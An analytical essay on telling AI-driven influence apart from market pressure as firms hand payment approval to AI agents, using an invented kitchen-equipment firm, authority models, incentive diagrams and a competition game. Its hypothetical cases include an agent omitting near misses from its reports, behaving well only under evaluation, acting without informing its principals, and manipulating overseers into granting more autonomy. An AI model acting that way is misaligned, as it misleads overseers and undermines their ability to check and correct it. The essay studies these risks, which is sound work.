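# Telling AI influence apart from market pressure in the growth of delegation to AI

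## Delegation to AI and two explanations of its growth

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system take a decision or action that a person previously took or approved, such as when an assistant chooses and buys a shopper's phone charger or a bank's software rejects a loan application that a clerk used to assess. People and firms have delegated more since AI companies began selling systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. One explanation is commercial pressure, because delegating saves money and rivals are already doing it. Another is that AI systems influence the decision in favor of delegating through what they tell, or fail to tell, the people making it. Both could be true at once, and an outside observer may be unable to tell them apart.

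An imaginary firm of about 300 people supplies kitchen equipment to restaurants and pays some 2,000 invoices a month. An AI agent already reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order and delivery note, and proposes to pay it, hold it or query it. The finance director then signs off the batch. The firm is deciding whether to let the agent release payments without sign-off. Real finance departments face the same choice. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. Finance departments have traditionally split those powers between different people, so that nobody can invent a supplier and then pay it.

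Researchers define delegation differently. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define it as the transfer of authority to execute a task, which always includes some discretion because people give agents loose instructions. An agent told to "pay valid invoices on time", for example, must decide whether an invoice 2% above the agreed price is valid. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that delegation also assigns responsibility, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes any case where someone adopts an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking. By that standard, a finance director who approves a batch of AI-recommended payments with little checking has delegated, even if the firm's rules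 don't count it as delegation. Delegation defined as a transfer of authority is easier to work with because a change of permissions leaves a record, but approvals like the finance director's also matter and need a separate term.

The principal is the party that grants the authority and can, at least formally, withdraw it. Here the principal is the firm, with the finance director acting for it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software use their online accounts, includes withdrawal in its definition: the account holder can revoke the permission at any time and remains the contracting party throughout. Payments fit this a little awkwardly, because revoking the agent's permission does not bring back money it has already sent. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions like this than on, say, drafting an email.

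"Agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. They treat autonomy as one dimension among several, and define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Autonomy in this sense is a property of the system, but the firm decides how much authority to grant it. The payments agent might be able to run the whole process unaided today, and the finance director could still keep the sign-off. An agent can therefore become more autonomous without the firm delegating more to it, though greater autonomy does make delegating more tempting.

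### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have rights over a board that they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. This gap arises from unequal information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, a boss who does so is likely to pick something worse.

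Their model makes this precise. Write *E* for the chance that the principal learns enough to judge for herself, and *e* for the chance that the subordinate does. *B* is what the principal gains from her own preferred choice. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Looking into things costs her *g(E)*. When she keeps the formal right to decide, her expected payoff is

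EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases she has looked into and decides herself, and the second covers the rest, where she approves whatever the subordinate proposes. She keeps checking until the gain from a little more checking, (1 − αe)B, equals the extra cost. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of all decisions, and that share can change a lot even when the right to decide stays with her.

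Some invented numbers show how far. Let the payments agent be the subordinate, set B at 1, and let the cost of checking be cE²/2, which gives E = (1 − αe)/c. Suppose that on the awkward invoices the agent has a proposal 90% of the time (e = 0.9), that α is 0.5, and that c is 1. The finance director then looks properly into 55% of the cases, and the agent has real authority over about 40% of them. Now change one thing at a time:

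- The firm cuts a post in accounts, her time gets scarcer, and c doubles to 2. She looks into about 28% of cases, and the agent's share rises to 65%.
- Her time costs what it did before, but she comes to believe that α is 0.8 when it is still 0.5. She again looks into 28% of cases, and the agent's share again rises to 65%.

In both versions she still signs every batch and the written policy has not changed by a word. Someone counting how often she overrules the agent would see nearly the same thing in each. Yet the first is a sensible response to a heavier workload and the second is a mistake. (The second goes a step beyond the original model, in which the principal knows α. A finance director has to estimate it, partly from what the software reports about its own work.)

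Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority downwards while formal authority stays at the top, including overload, urgency and control over the agenda. The less time the principal has before a decision loses its value, the more likely they are to approve it without a real investigation. A supplier who offers a discount for payment within ten days creates this pressure. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. If the payments agent sorts invoices into "routine" and "needs attention", and the finance director opens only the second pile, the agent's sorting determines most of what gets paid.

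One part of Aghion and Tirole's theory applies poorly to AI. They use "delegation" to mean only a transfer of formal authority, and in their model the main benefit of giving up the right to decide is that the subordinate works harder to find things out, knowing that nobody will overrule the result. Software does not get discouraged when a finance director rejects its proposals, so what she gains by delegating to it is mainly time.

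Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept final authority. This is a preference for formal authority, which protects people less than it seems to. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only when the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation; otherwise it risks becoming a formality. A person checking an agent's work may also miss the worst failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents go wrong, the failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

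Real authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules the agent, but warn that subordinates stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. The count is also ambiguous for the payments agent, because a finance director who rejects almost nothing may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading its proposals.

If real authority has been shifting to the AI for a year, dropping the human sign-off will seem to the firm like a small administrative change, because the sign-off rarely altered anything. In a survey of firms' permissions, the delegation will appear to date from that day, although most of the control may have moved months earlier.

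### Delegation in late 2026

More consumers can now delegate tasks to AI. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI launched them in Europe and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; they had previously required a $100 plan. Organisations also use AI that can act for them. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half described their AI as able to act by itself, according to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring,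 detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents.

Those two surveys each cover a single point in time, so they show a high level of delegation but not a rise, and some measures suggest a decline. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of agent-using firms that let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% to 56% between July and August. A change that large in one month may partly reflect who answered. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use of its Claude models, as opposed to handing over whole tasks, rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026. Agents are reaching more people and can do more for them, but willingness to drop human review has not risen steadily alongside.

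### Two explanations

Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm drops the sign-off in March. On the market explanation, it did so because two competitors already had, the finance director's hours are expensive, and the owners had seen the competitors' margins. On the influence explanation, the finance director read the agent's monthly summary of its own performance and asked a chatbot whether a firm of this size should automate payment approval. Together, the summary and the chatbot's answer made delegation look better than it was. The chatbot may have listed the savings in detail but barely mentioned fraud, or the summary may have left out the near misses. This could happen without anyone intending it. But if the chatbot's answer was accurate and complete, the firm learned something true about a useful product, and the influence explanation does not apply, however persuasive the answer was.

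The cause is thought to matter because the two explanations call for different remedies and involve different dangers. If chatbots oversell automation, developers can correct the advice, and a finance director can get a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell. Better advice does much less for a firm that already sees the risk but expects to lose customers if it holds back. The remedy would then have to apply to its competitors too, for instance a rule on who must approve payments. The influence explanation also raises a worry about control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system may affect outcomes by influencing a person who holds the relevant decision rights, so limits on the system's own actions do not cover everything it can bring about. If that influence extends to decisions about how much authority AI systems get, the people setting the limits are relying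 on the systems they are meant to limit. Market pressure alone could also end badly. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, many small handovers that each make sense locally could add up to people losing control of society.

The claim that the chatbot's advice caused the firm to drop the sign-off means that the same firm, in the same month and with the same competitors and wage bill, would have kept the sign-off without the advice. This is a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else had been the same. In the counterfactual for the market explanation, the finance director gets the same advice, but no competitor has moved and the savings are trivial. Nobody can observe either counterfactual, because the firm made its decision only once, under the conditions it faced.

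The natural substitute is to compare different firms. Suppose the finance directors of 100 firms asked a chatbot about automating payments and those of another 100 did not, and that 60 firms in the first group drop the sign-off, against 30 in the second. The difference may not be due to the advice, because finance directors who are already keen on automation are more likely both to ask a chatbot and to drop the sign-off. Suppose 80 of the 100 who asked were enthusiasts, against 20 of the 100 who didn't, and that 70% of enthusiasts and 20% of sceptics drop the sign-off whether they ask or not. Then 56 + 4 = 60 firms in the first group drop it and 14 + 16 = 30 in the second, so enthusiasm accounts for the whole gap and the advice has no effect.

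Enthusiasm is a confounder here, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. Confounders can just as easily make the market explanation look stronger than it is. If the vendor releases a version of the agent that makes half as many errors, competitors will adopt it, and the kitchen-equipment firm may too, because it works better. An observer who sees the firm adopt it a month or two after its competitors could attribute this to competitive pressure, even though the firm would have bought the new version if it had no competitors.

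## What counts as influence by an AI system

A definition of influence has to separate the effect an AI system has by being useful from the effect it has by giving people a wrong impression. A finance director might stop requiring sign-off on an AI agent's payments because the agent has made no mistakes for a year, or because a chatbot oversold the idea. Software changes her mind in both cases, but if both count as influence, so does almost every purchase of a product that works, and nobody could distinguish the influence explanation from the market explanation.

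Existing definitions don't settle what counts as influence by an AI system. Most of them concern manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Six cases

In each of these cases the kitchen-equipment firm ends up handing more work to AI:

- The payments agent handles invoices well for a year, and the finance director stops checking them.
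- A chatbot tells her that firms of this size usually save money by automating approvals. This is true, and the chatbot also describes the fraud risk properly.
- Another chatbot gives the same advice but exaggerates the savings, because the text it learned from is full of enthusiastic articles about AI. Nobody wanted it to exaggerate.
- The vendor of the payments agent has trained its help assistant to sell upgrades, and the assistant recommends a version that pays without sign-off.
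- The agent's monthly summary leaves out payments that it nearly sent to the wrong account, so the firm keeps the agent and gives it more to do.
- A purchasing agent, which the firm already trusts with small orders, needs credit checks on new suppliers. It hires an AI service instead of the bureau whose staff used to do them, and nobody at the firm hears about the change.

To sort cases of possible AI influence, it helps to ask whether different messages would have changed the decision to delegate, whether the messages went beyond the evidence, and whose aim, if anyone's, explains them.

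| Case | Different messages, different decision? | Beyond the evidence? | Whose aim? | AI-driven influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | Not unless they hid the record | No | The firm's | No |
| Truthful advice | Yes | No | The director's, who asked | No |
| Advice tilted by training data | Yes, if the exaggeration tipped it | Yes | Nobody's | Yes |
| Vendor's sales assistant | Yes, if the pitch tipped it | Usually | The vendor's | Yes, as far as the pitch misleads |
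| Hidden errors | Yes | Yes, by omission | Perhaps nobody's | Yes |
| Agent hiring an agent | Yes, if the director would have objected | Depends on how good the AI service is | Unclear | Sometimes |

Intent doesn't determine whether a chatbot counts as an influence. The tilted chatbot counts because it moved the firm further toward automation than the facts would have, even though nobody wanted it to exaggerate. The developer of the truthful chatbot may be delighted when customers automate, but that chatbot doesn't count because the firm learned only true things from it.

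AI-driven influence, then, is the part of a change in delegation that results from what an AI system says, shows or withholds, beyond its real usefulness for the task. To measure it, one would compare the messages people got with an accurate and complete account, keeping the software, the prices and the competitors the same. If *D* is the share of firms that delegate,

influence = D(actual messages) − D(accurate messages).

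In an invented example, 20 out of 100 similar firms would drop the sign-off with no advice, 35 after an accurate account, and 50 after hearing what the chatbot told them. The chatbot's advice added 30 firms, 15 because of true information and 15 because of influence. Comparing the advice with no advice would count all 30 as influence, doubling the estimate. If the chatbot had undersold automation, the figure for influence would be negative.

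The accurate account is hard to specify. Research on recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media, has the same problem. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether the absence of a recommender would mean a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. Similarly, two honest accountants could weigh the fraud risk in payments differently. If their accounts would lead 30 and 40 firms to delegate, the influence lies somewhere between 10 and 20 firms, and more data on the chatbot won't narrow that range.

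Checking that each sentence is true is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. The payments agent could similarly mislead with an accurate percentage. If 20 of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices are awkward, and the agent gets half of those wrong and everything else right, its summary can truthfully report 99.5% accuracy. Yet it is wrong half the time on the invoices where a sign-off matters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite the EU's Court of Justice for the point that accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

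Misleading messages also fail quite often, so a test for influence still has to ask whether the message changed the decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics; in another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds. Counting the misleading sentences in a chatbot's advice would therefore be a poor way to estimate its influence.

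Their comparison group also does not quite suit this definition. Its participants read information cards that favoured one side too, so the difference between the groups shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. A study of AI-driven influence would need a comparison group that read a balanced account.

### The vendor's assistant and the purchasing agent

The vendor's assistant might recommend the upgrade to a firm that would benefit from it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) has a comparable example, in which an agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve that person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

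By the definition here, a sound recommendation from an interested party is mostly just useful information. But an accurate and complete account would also disclose the interest. If a finance director knew that the vendor had trained the assistant to sell, she would probably discount its advice, and any delegation this would have prevented counts as influence. The vendor's wish for revenue is also a market cause, and it works through the assistant's messages, so both explanations apply here.

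The purchasing agent is a stranger case because it doesn't persuade anybody. Firms already use similar agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. It also describes an Anthropic demonstration in which employees' agents traded real belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. A seller's agent could therefore get better terms from the firm's agent without any person reading the exchange.

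The definition compares what happened with what the finance director would have decided if she had received an accurate report, which she never did. If the AI service is cheaper than the bureau and just as good, she would have approved the switch, so influence is zero. If the agent passed over a better bureau, an accurate report might have stopped the switch, in which case the whole change counts as influence. The agent might have made that choice because of a pro-AI tilt, a tendency to rate AI options more favourably than the evidence supports, or simply because it buys on price. Winning work through low prices and good ratings is ordinary competition. In a simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the AI worker with the largest market share had the lowest winning bids of all those compared, and its ratings were close to the best.

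### Why good work does not count

No correction would remove the effect of good work. To keep the finance director checking, someone would have to hide the agent's record from her or make the agent perform worse. Telling her the truth would be enough to remove the exaggerating chatbot's effect.

A serious objection to this is that an employee who wanted control of the accounts would start by managing them very well, and a year of clean invoices is also something the agent shows the director. If the concern is how much authority AI systems end up with, trust earned through performance shifts authority to them just as surely as a sales pitch does, and may well shift more, since people discount sales pitches.

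In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count an interaction with an AI system as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Neither changed behaviour nor deference is enough on its own. On this account, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. The finance director who relies on a good agent has not been disempowered either, because she believes something true about it and acts on her own priorities.

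That reply works only if the past record is a fair guide to what the agent will do next. The European Commission describes a system that learns to recognise when it is under evaluation, suspends its undesirable behaviour, and resumes it once the evaluation ends. If the payments agent is careful only while someone signs the batches, the director can learn very little from a year of clean invoices about the year after she stops signing. The record is then misleading, and the case belongs with hidden errors. She can't tell from the record whether the agent is careful only when supervised, so she would have to test it in conditions that it can't distinguish from unsupervised work.

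Part of the objection still holds, because gradual disempowerment could happen even if people delegated only to useful products and had accurate beliefs about them. Classifying an AI system's good work as usefulness rather than influence implies only that better information would not have prevented the delegation. The delegation could still have been unwise.

### Manipulation

Much of the literature uses the narrower idea of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe it along four axes, and find trouble with each:

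- Incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training. Training may still fail to produce the behaviour. And a system with random initial settings could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone without any incentive.
- Intent. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Leaving it out, though, would catch harmful things that a system did once by accident while trying out actions.
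- Covertness. This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. People can be ignorant of how a system decides, how its developer trained it, or that it is operating at all, and it isn't clear which of these should matter.
- Harm. On one proposal that they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Deciding which changes of belief leave a person worse off involves value judgments that people will contest.

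The chatbot trained on enthusiastic sources scores low on most of these. It may have had no incentive to exaggerate beyond imitating those sources, and it may not have planned anything. The finance director knew she was asking for advice, but not that the advice was slanted. The firm may even benefit if no one ever defrauds it. It is therefore doubtful that this counts as manipulation, but it is clearly AI-driven influence.

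Other definitions exclude it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and the chatbot has no objective to hide. Akbulut and colleagues require the manipulator to deliberately bypass or weaken a person's reasoning. But they distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process, which undermines someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails.

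Covertness misses some cases of influence, though it seems the most natural criterion. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, since a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips as a counterexample. A payments agent might write that the director's sign-off delayed 40 payments this month and that some of the suppliers are struggling. The director can see what the message is for and may still give in. Whether this counts as AI-driven influence depends on whether the delays really hurt the suppliers and whether the message left out what the sign-off prevented, both of which are easier to check than covertness.

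### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the idea of incentive an exact form. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decision, the relevant facts about the world, and the utility that training maximises. Suppose the vendor trains the payments agent on customers' ratings of its monthly summaries. A small diagram would look like this:

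invoice records → monthly summary → director's confidence → director's rating

director's confidence → sign-off kept or dropped

The summary is the decision and the rating is the utility. The agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X*, such as the director's confidence, if for every optimal policy π*

E<sub>π*</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa<sup>D</sup>] ≠ E<sub>π*</sub>[U | pa<sup>D</sup>].

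Here pa<sup>D</sup> is what the agent observes before deciding, in this case the invoice records. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if *X* took the value it would have under some decision *d*, while everything else stayed the same. If the two differ, the agent can gain utility through its effect on *X*.

Suppose a month has two near misses, and the rating is 1 if the director is confident and 0 if she isn't. Suppose also that a summary that omits the near misses leaves her confident 90% of the time, while a full summary does so 40% of the time. The optimal policy omits them, which gives an expected rating of 0.9. If the summary stayed the same but her confidence were what it would have been after reading the full one, the expected rating would be 0.4. Because these expected ratings differ, there is a control incentive on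 her confidence.

The arrows alone are often enough to tell whether a control incentive is possible. A diagram allows a control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. The director's confidence is on such a path, but the sign-off isn't, because no arrow leads from it to the rating. So the training rewards the agent for making her confident but not for getting rid of the sign-off, though the sign-off may still disappear as a side effect. If the vendor also rewarded the agent for each payment released without review, there would be an arrow from the sign-off to the utility, and the incentive would extend to delegation itself.

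Some evidence from outside the example supports the link from confidence to rating. Sharma and colleagues studied users' feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The users were consumers, often discussing relationships or health, and a finance director might rate more strictly.

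Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove an incentive. Their recommender is rewarded for actual clicks, so it can gain by changing what users think. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, it gains nothing by doing so. The vendor could similarly score each summary against an audited list of errors. The auditor would have to compile that list without relying on the agent's log, or the agent could still gain by influencing the list through the log.

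The diagrams show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, and they are only reliable if the arrows are correct. They can also miss influence. For example, a chatbot that exaggerates because it imitates enthusiastic articles might have no control incentive on anyone's confidence, even if it raises that confidence.

### Intention

A system's intention is its reason for acting, as distinct from its incentives, which concern what training rewards. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were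 going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

Formally, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes outcomes *O* if there is an alternative policy π̂, and a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, such that

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[U<sub>Y<sub>π</sub>|W</sub>].

The right-hand side is the utility of the alternative when the variables in *Y* take the values they would have had under π. *W* is the set of circumstances in which they are guaranteed to take those values, and for *O* it must include the actual circumstances. No smaller *Y* or *W* may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car. *Y* can contain several outcomes because an agent may act for a combination of reasons, none of them enough alone. As with control incentives, an agent can intend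 an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility.

Nobody can work out a commercial model's utilities from its documentation, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. To test the payments agent, one could run a copy for which the sign-off is permanently removed, whatever the summary contains. If the copy starts reporting near misses, that is evidence that the original left them out to get rid of the sign-off. If it still leaves them out, getting rid of the sign-off was not a sufficient reason on its own, and the cause may be a badly designed template.

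This test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was, or made the model weigh harm more heavily. If so, the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn, as the test would imply. Telling the payments agent that nobody signs the batches any more could have a similar effect. It might report more near misses because the situation now looks riskier, and an investigator would mistake this caution for evidence of a motive it already had.

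### Influence without an aim

Whether something counts as influence should not depend on the results of such tests. If a sentence leads the finance director to drop the sign-off, it has the same effect whether a vendor planned it or a model learned it from a trade magazine. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses how to evaluate cases where AI output misleads people and no identifiable human intention accounts for it. That is a hard question about blame, but it doesn't have to be answered to estimate how many firms the output influenced.

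The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and the final text added the reference to effect. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it.

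The ban is still much narrower than AI-driven influence. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply, including actual or likely significant harm. The Commission also says that incidental false output may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. A chatbot that recommends automation slightly too often would probably be legal.

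Aim matters much more for predicting what happens next. Where the law requires an intention, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could impute it from the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. These may be good enough for assigning responsibility, but they predict different behaviour. Suppose the firm insists that every summary include a count of near misses. If a bad template caused the omission, this fixes the problem. But a system that has learned to pursue the director's confidence may start listing near misses as "queries resolved". Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of agents that relies on whether they would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. A vendor with sales targets also adapts, though it may need a new release to do so.

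The errors should also turn up in different places. Enthusiasm absorbed from training data will probably bias advice about many kinds of AI products, including ones the chatbot's developer doesn't sell. An aim should bias advice mainly where doing so furthers the aim, and a capable system might suppress that bias during testing. If a researcher finds that a chatbot's absorbed enthusiasm swayed 15 firms in 100 this year, and neither the model nor the market changes, the figure is a reasonable guess for next year. For a system that adapts to the people checking it, the same figure could be out of date as soon as they act on it.

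## What counts as growth driven by markets

Market-driven growth is the part of a change in delegation that results from people responding to costs, profits, rivals, investors or vendors' commercial decisions. A finance director can respond to all of these without reading anything an AI system wrote. Any of four commercial causes could lead the kitchen-equipment firm to end the sign-off on payments, and what would make the firm bring the sign-off back depends on the cause.

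The simplest case is delegation that saves a firm more money than it loses. If the finance director spends a minute on each of 2,000 monthly invoices, her checks take about 33 hours a month and, at $100 an hour, cost about $40,000 a year. If dropping them adds a 5% chance each year of losing $400,000 to a fraudulent supplier, the expected loss is $20,000, so the firm saves about $20,000 a year on average. That saving doesn't depend on having competitors. If the added chance of fraud were three times as high, the expected loss would be $60,000, and dropping the checks would no longer save money.

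Fear of falling behind can lead a firm to drop the sign-off even when the check is worth doing. If two competitors pay their suppliers on the day an invoice arrives, the suppliers may send them scarce ovens first. The finance director can't see how her competitors handle invoices, so she acts on what she believes they do. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), an interview study, describes the stress of seeing competitors announce their uses of AI and then having to explain what one's own firm is doing. Firms announce successes more readily than failures, so people probably overestimate how well their competitors are doing with AI.

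Investors and managers can also push through a change that does the firm no good, because the person deciding answers to them. The same interviews describe companies getting AI ideas from advisers and investors without looking for good uses themselves. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which half of chief executives believed their job stability depended on successfully integrating AI in 2026. If the kitchen-equipment firm's owners want to hear about automation at the next board meeting, the finance director may drop the sign-off to have something to report, and might not restore it even if fraud increased. But CIO Dive notes that executives also risk angering investors if they spend too much on AI for too little return.

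Finally, the vendor can influence the finance director's decision through pricing and design. It could charge less for the version that pays without sign-off, or turn on automatic release by default, so that she has to find the setting to turn it off. Either commercial decision would affect her directly, without a sales pitch from the help assistant.

### The argument that markets are enough

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that pressures like these could cost people control of society without any AI system trying to take it. Their argument has six steps:

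1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them.
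3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The drift spreads. Companies that grow rich by replacing staff can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules, which helps them replace more.
6. If enough systems drift together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to secure necessities.

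The third step depends on firms choosing AI over people, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute mainly to competition. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so a company that insists on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. A firm can also copy software for the cost of the computing power, whereas a new accounts clerk needs years of training, a minimum wage and social security contributions. Expectations add to the pressure. If the kitchen-equipment firm's owners think software will soon run accounts, they will stop training clerks, and in a few years nobody there will be able to check a payment properly.

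None of these steps requires an AI system to persuade anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could happen simply through people and institutions "following their local incentives". They don't rule persuasion out, however. Their chapter on culture describes AI systems that manipulate people, and their chapter on states has politicians turning to AI for advice on what laws to pass. The claim is that market and political incentives would be enough, which is compatible with AI influence speeding things up. (Researchers dispute whether AI systems that faithfully served their owners would prevent this outcome.)

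The argument goes back at least to 2021, when Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It describes a "production web" of companies that automate management, trade mostly with each other, and end up beyond human control. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the others automate too. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies, and it ends the same way each time. Critch argues that when whoever carries out a given step stops, competition to produce more can lead someone else to take over, much as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one person wanders off. Realigning or shutting down a single AI system might therefore change little.

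Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also treats competition as central and describes a case very like the payments decision. People check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks for efficiency, and companies that hold back lose out to competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms. But Hendrycks also predicts that power-seeking systems will "purposefully manipulate their human overseers into delegating more freedom in decision-making". His account therefore includes both market pressure and AI influence, and citing it only for market pressure leaves out the influence.

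### A game between two firms

A small game shows the core of the market argument. The kitchen-equipment firm and its main rival each decide whether to keep the sign-off or hand payments over to an agent. The numbers are invented yearly profits, and the kitchen-equipment firm's come first.

| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps sign-off** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Firm hands over** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

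If the rival keeps the sign-off, the firm earns 12 by handing it over and 10 by keeping it. If the rival hands it over, the firm earns 7 by doing the same and 5 by keeping it. Handing it over earns the firm 2 more whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms hand over the sign-off and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

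The numbers could arise as follows. Delegating to AI costs a firm 3, because the extra fraud outweighs the time saved. It also lets the firm pay suppliers at once and get scarce stock first, which takes 5 in business from a slower rival. If only one firm delegates, it gets 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 and its rival gets 10 − 5 = 5. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each gets 10 − 3 = 7.

More generally, let *c* be the net cost of handing over and *w* the business that moves to the faster firm. Handing over then gains a firm *w − c* whatever its rival does, and the two firms are in a dilemma whenever

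w > c > 0.

If *c* is negative, automation saves money in its own right, and both firms are better off. If *c* is larger than *w*, neither firm automates. So competition produces the bad outcome only when the change hurts the firm making it and the prize for making it first is large enough.

This model includes no messages from AI systems. Better advice from chatbots would not change what either firm does, because both already understand their position perfectly. A rule requiring both to keep the sign-off would be worth 3 a year to each of them.

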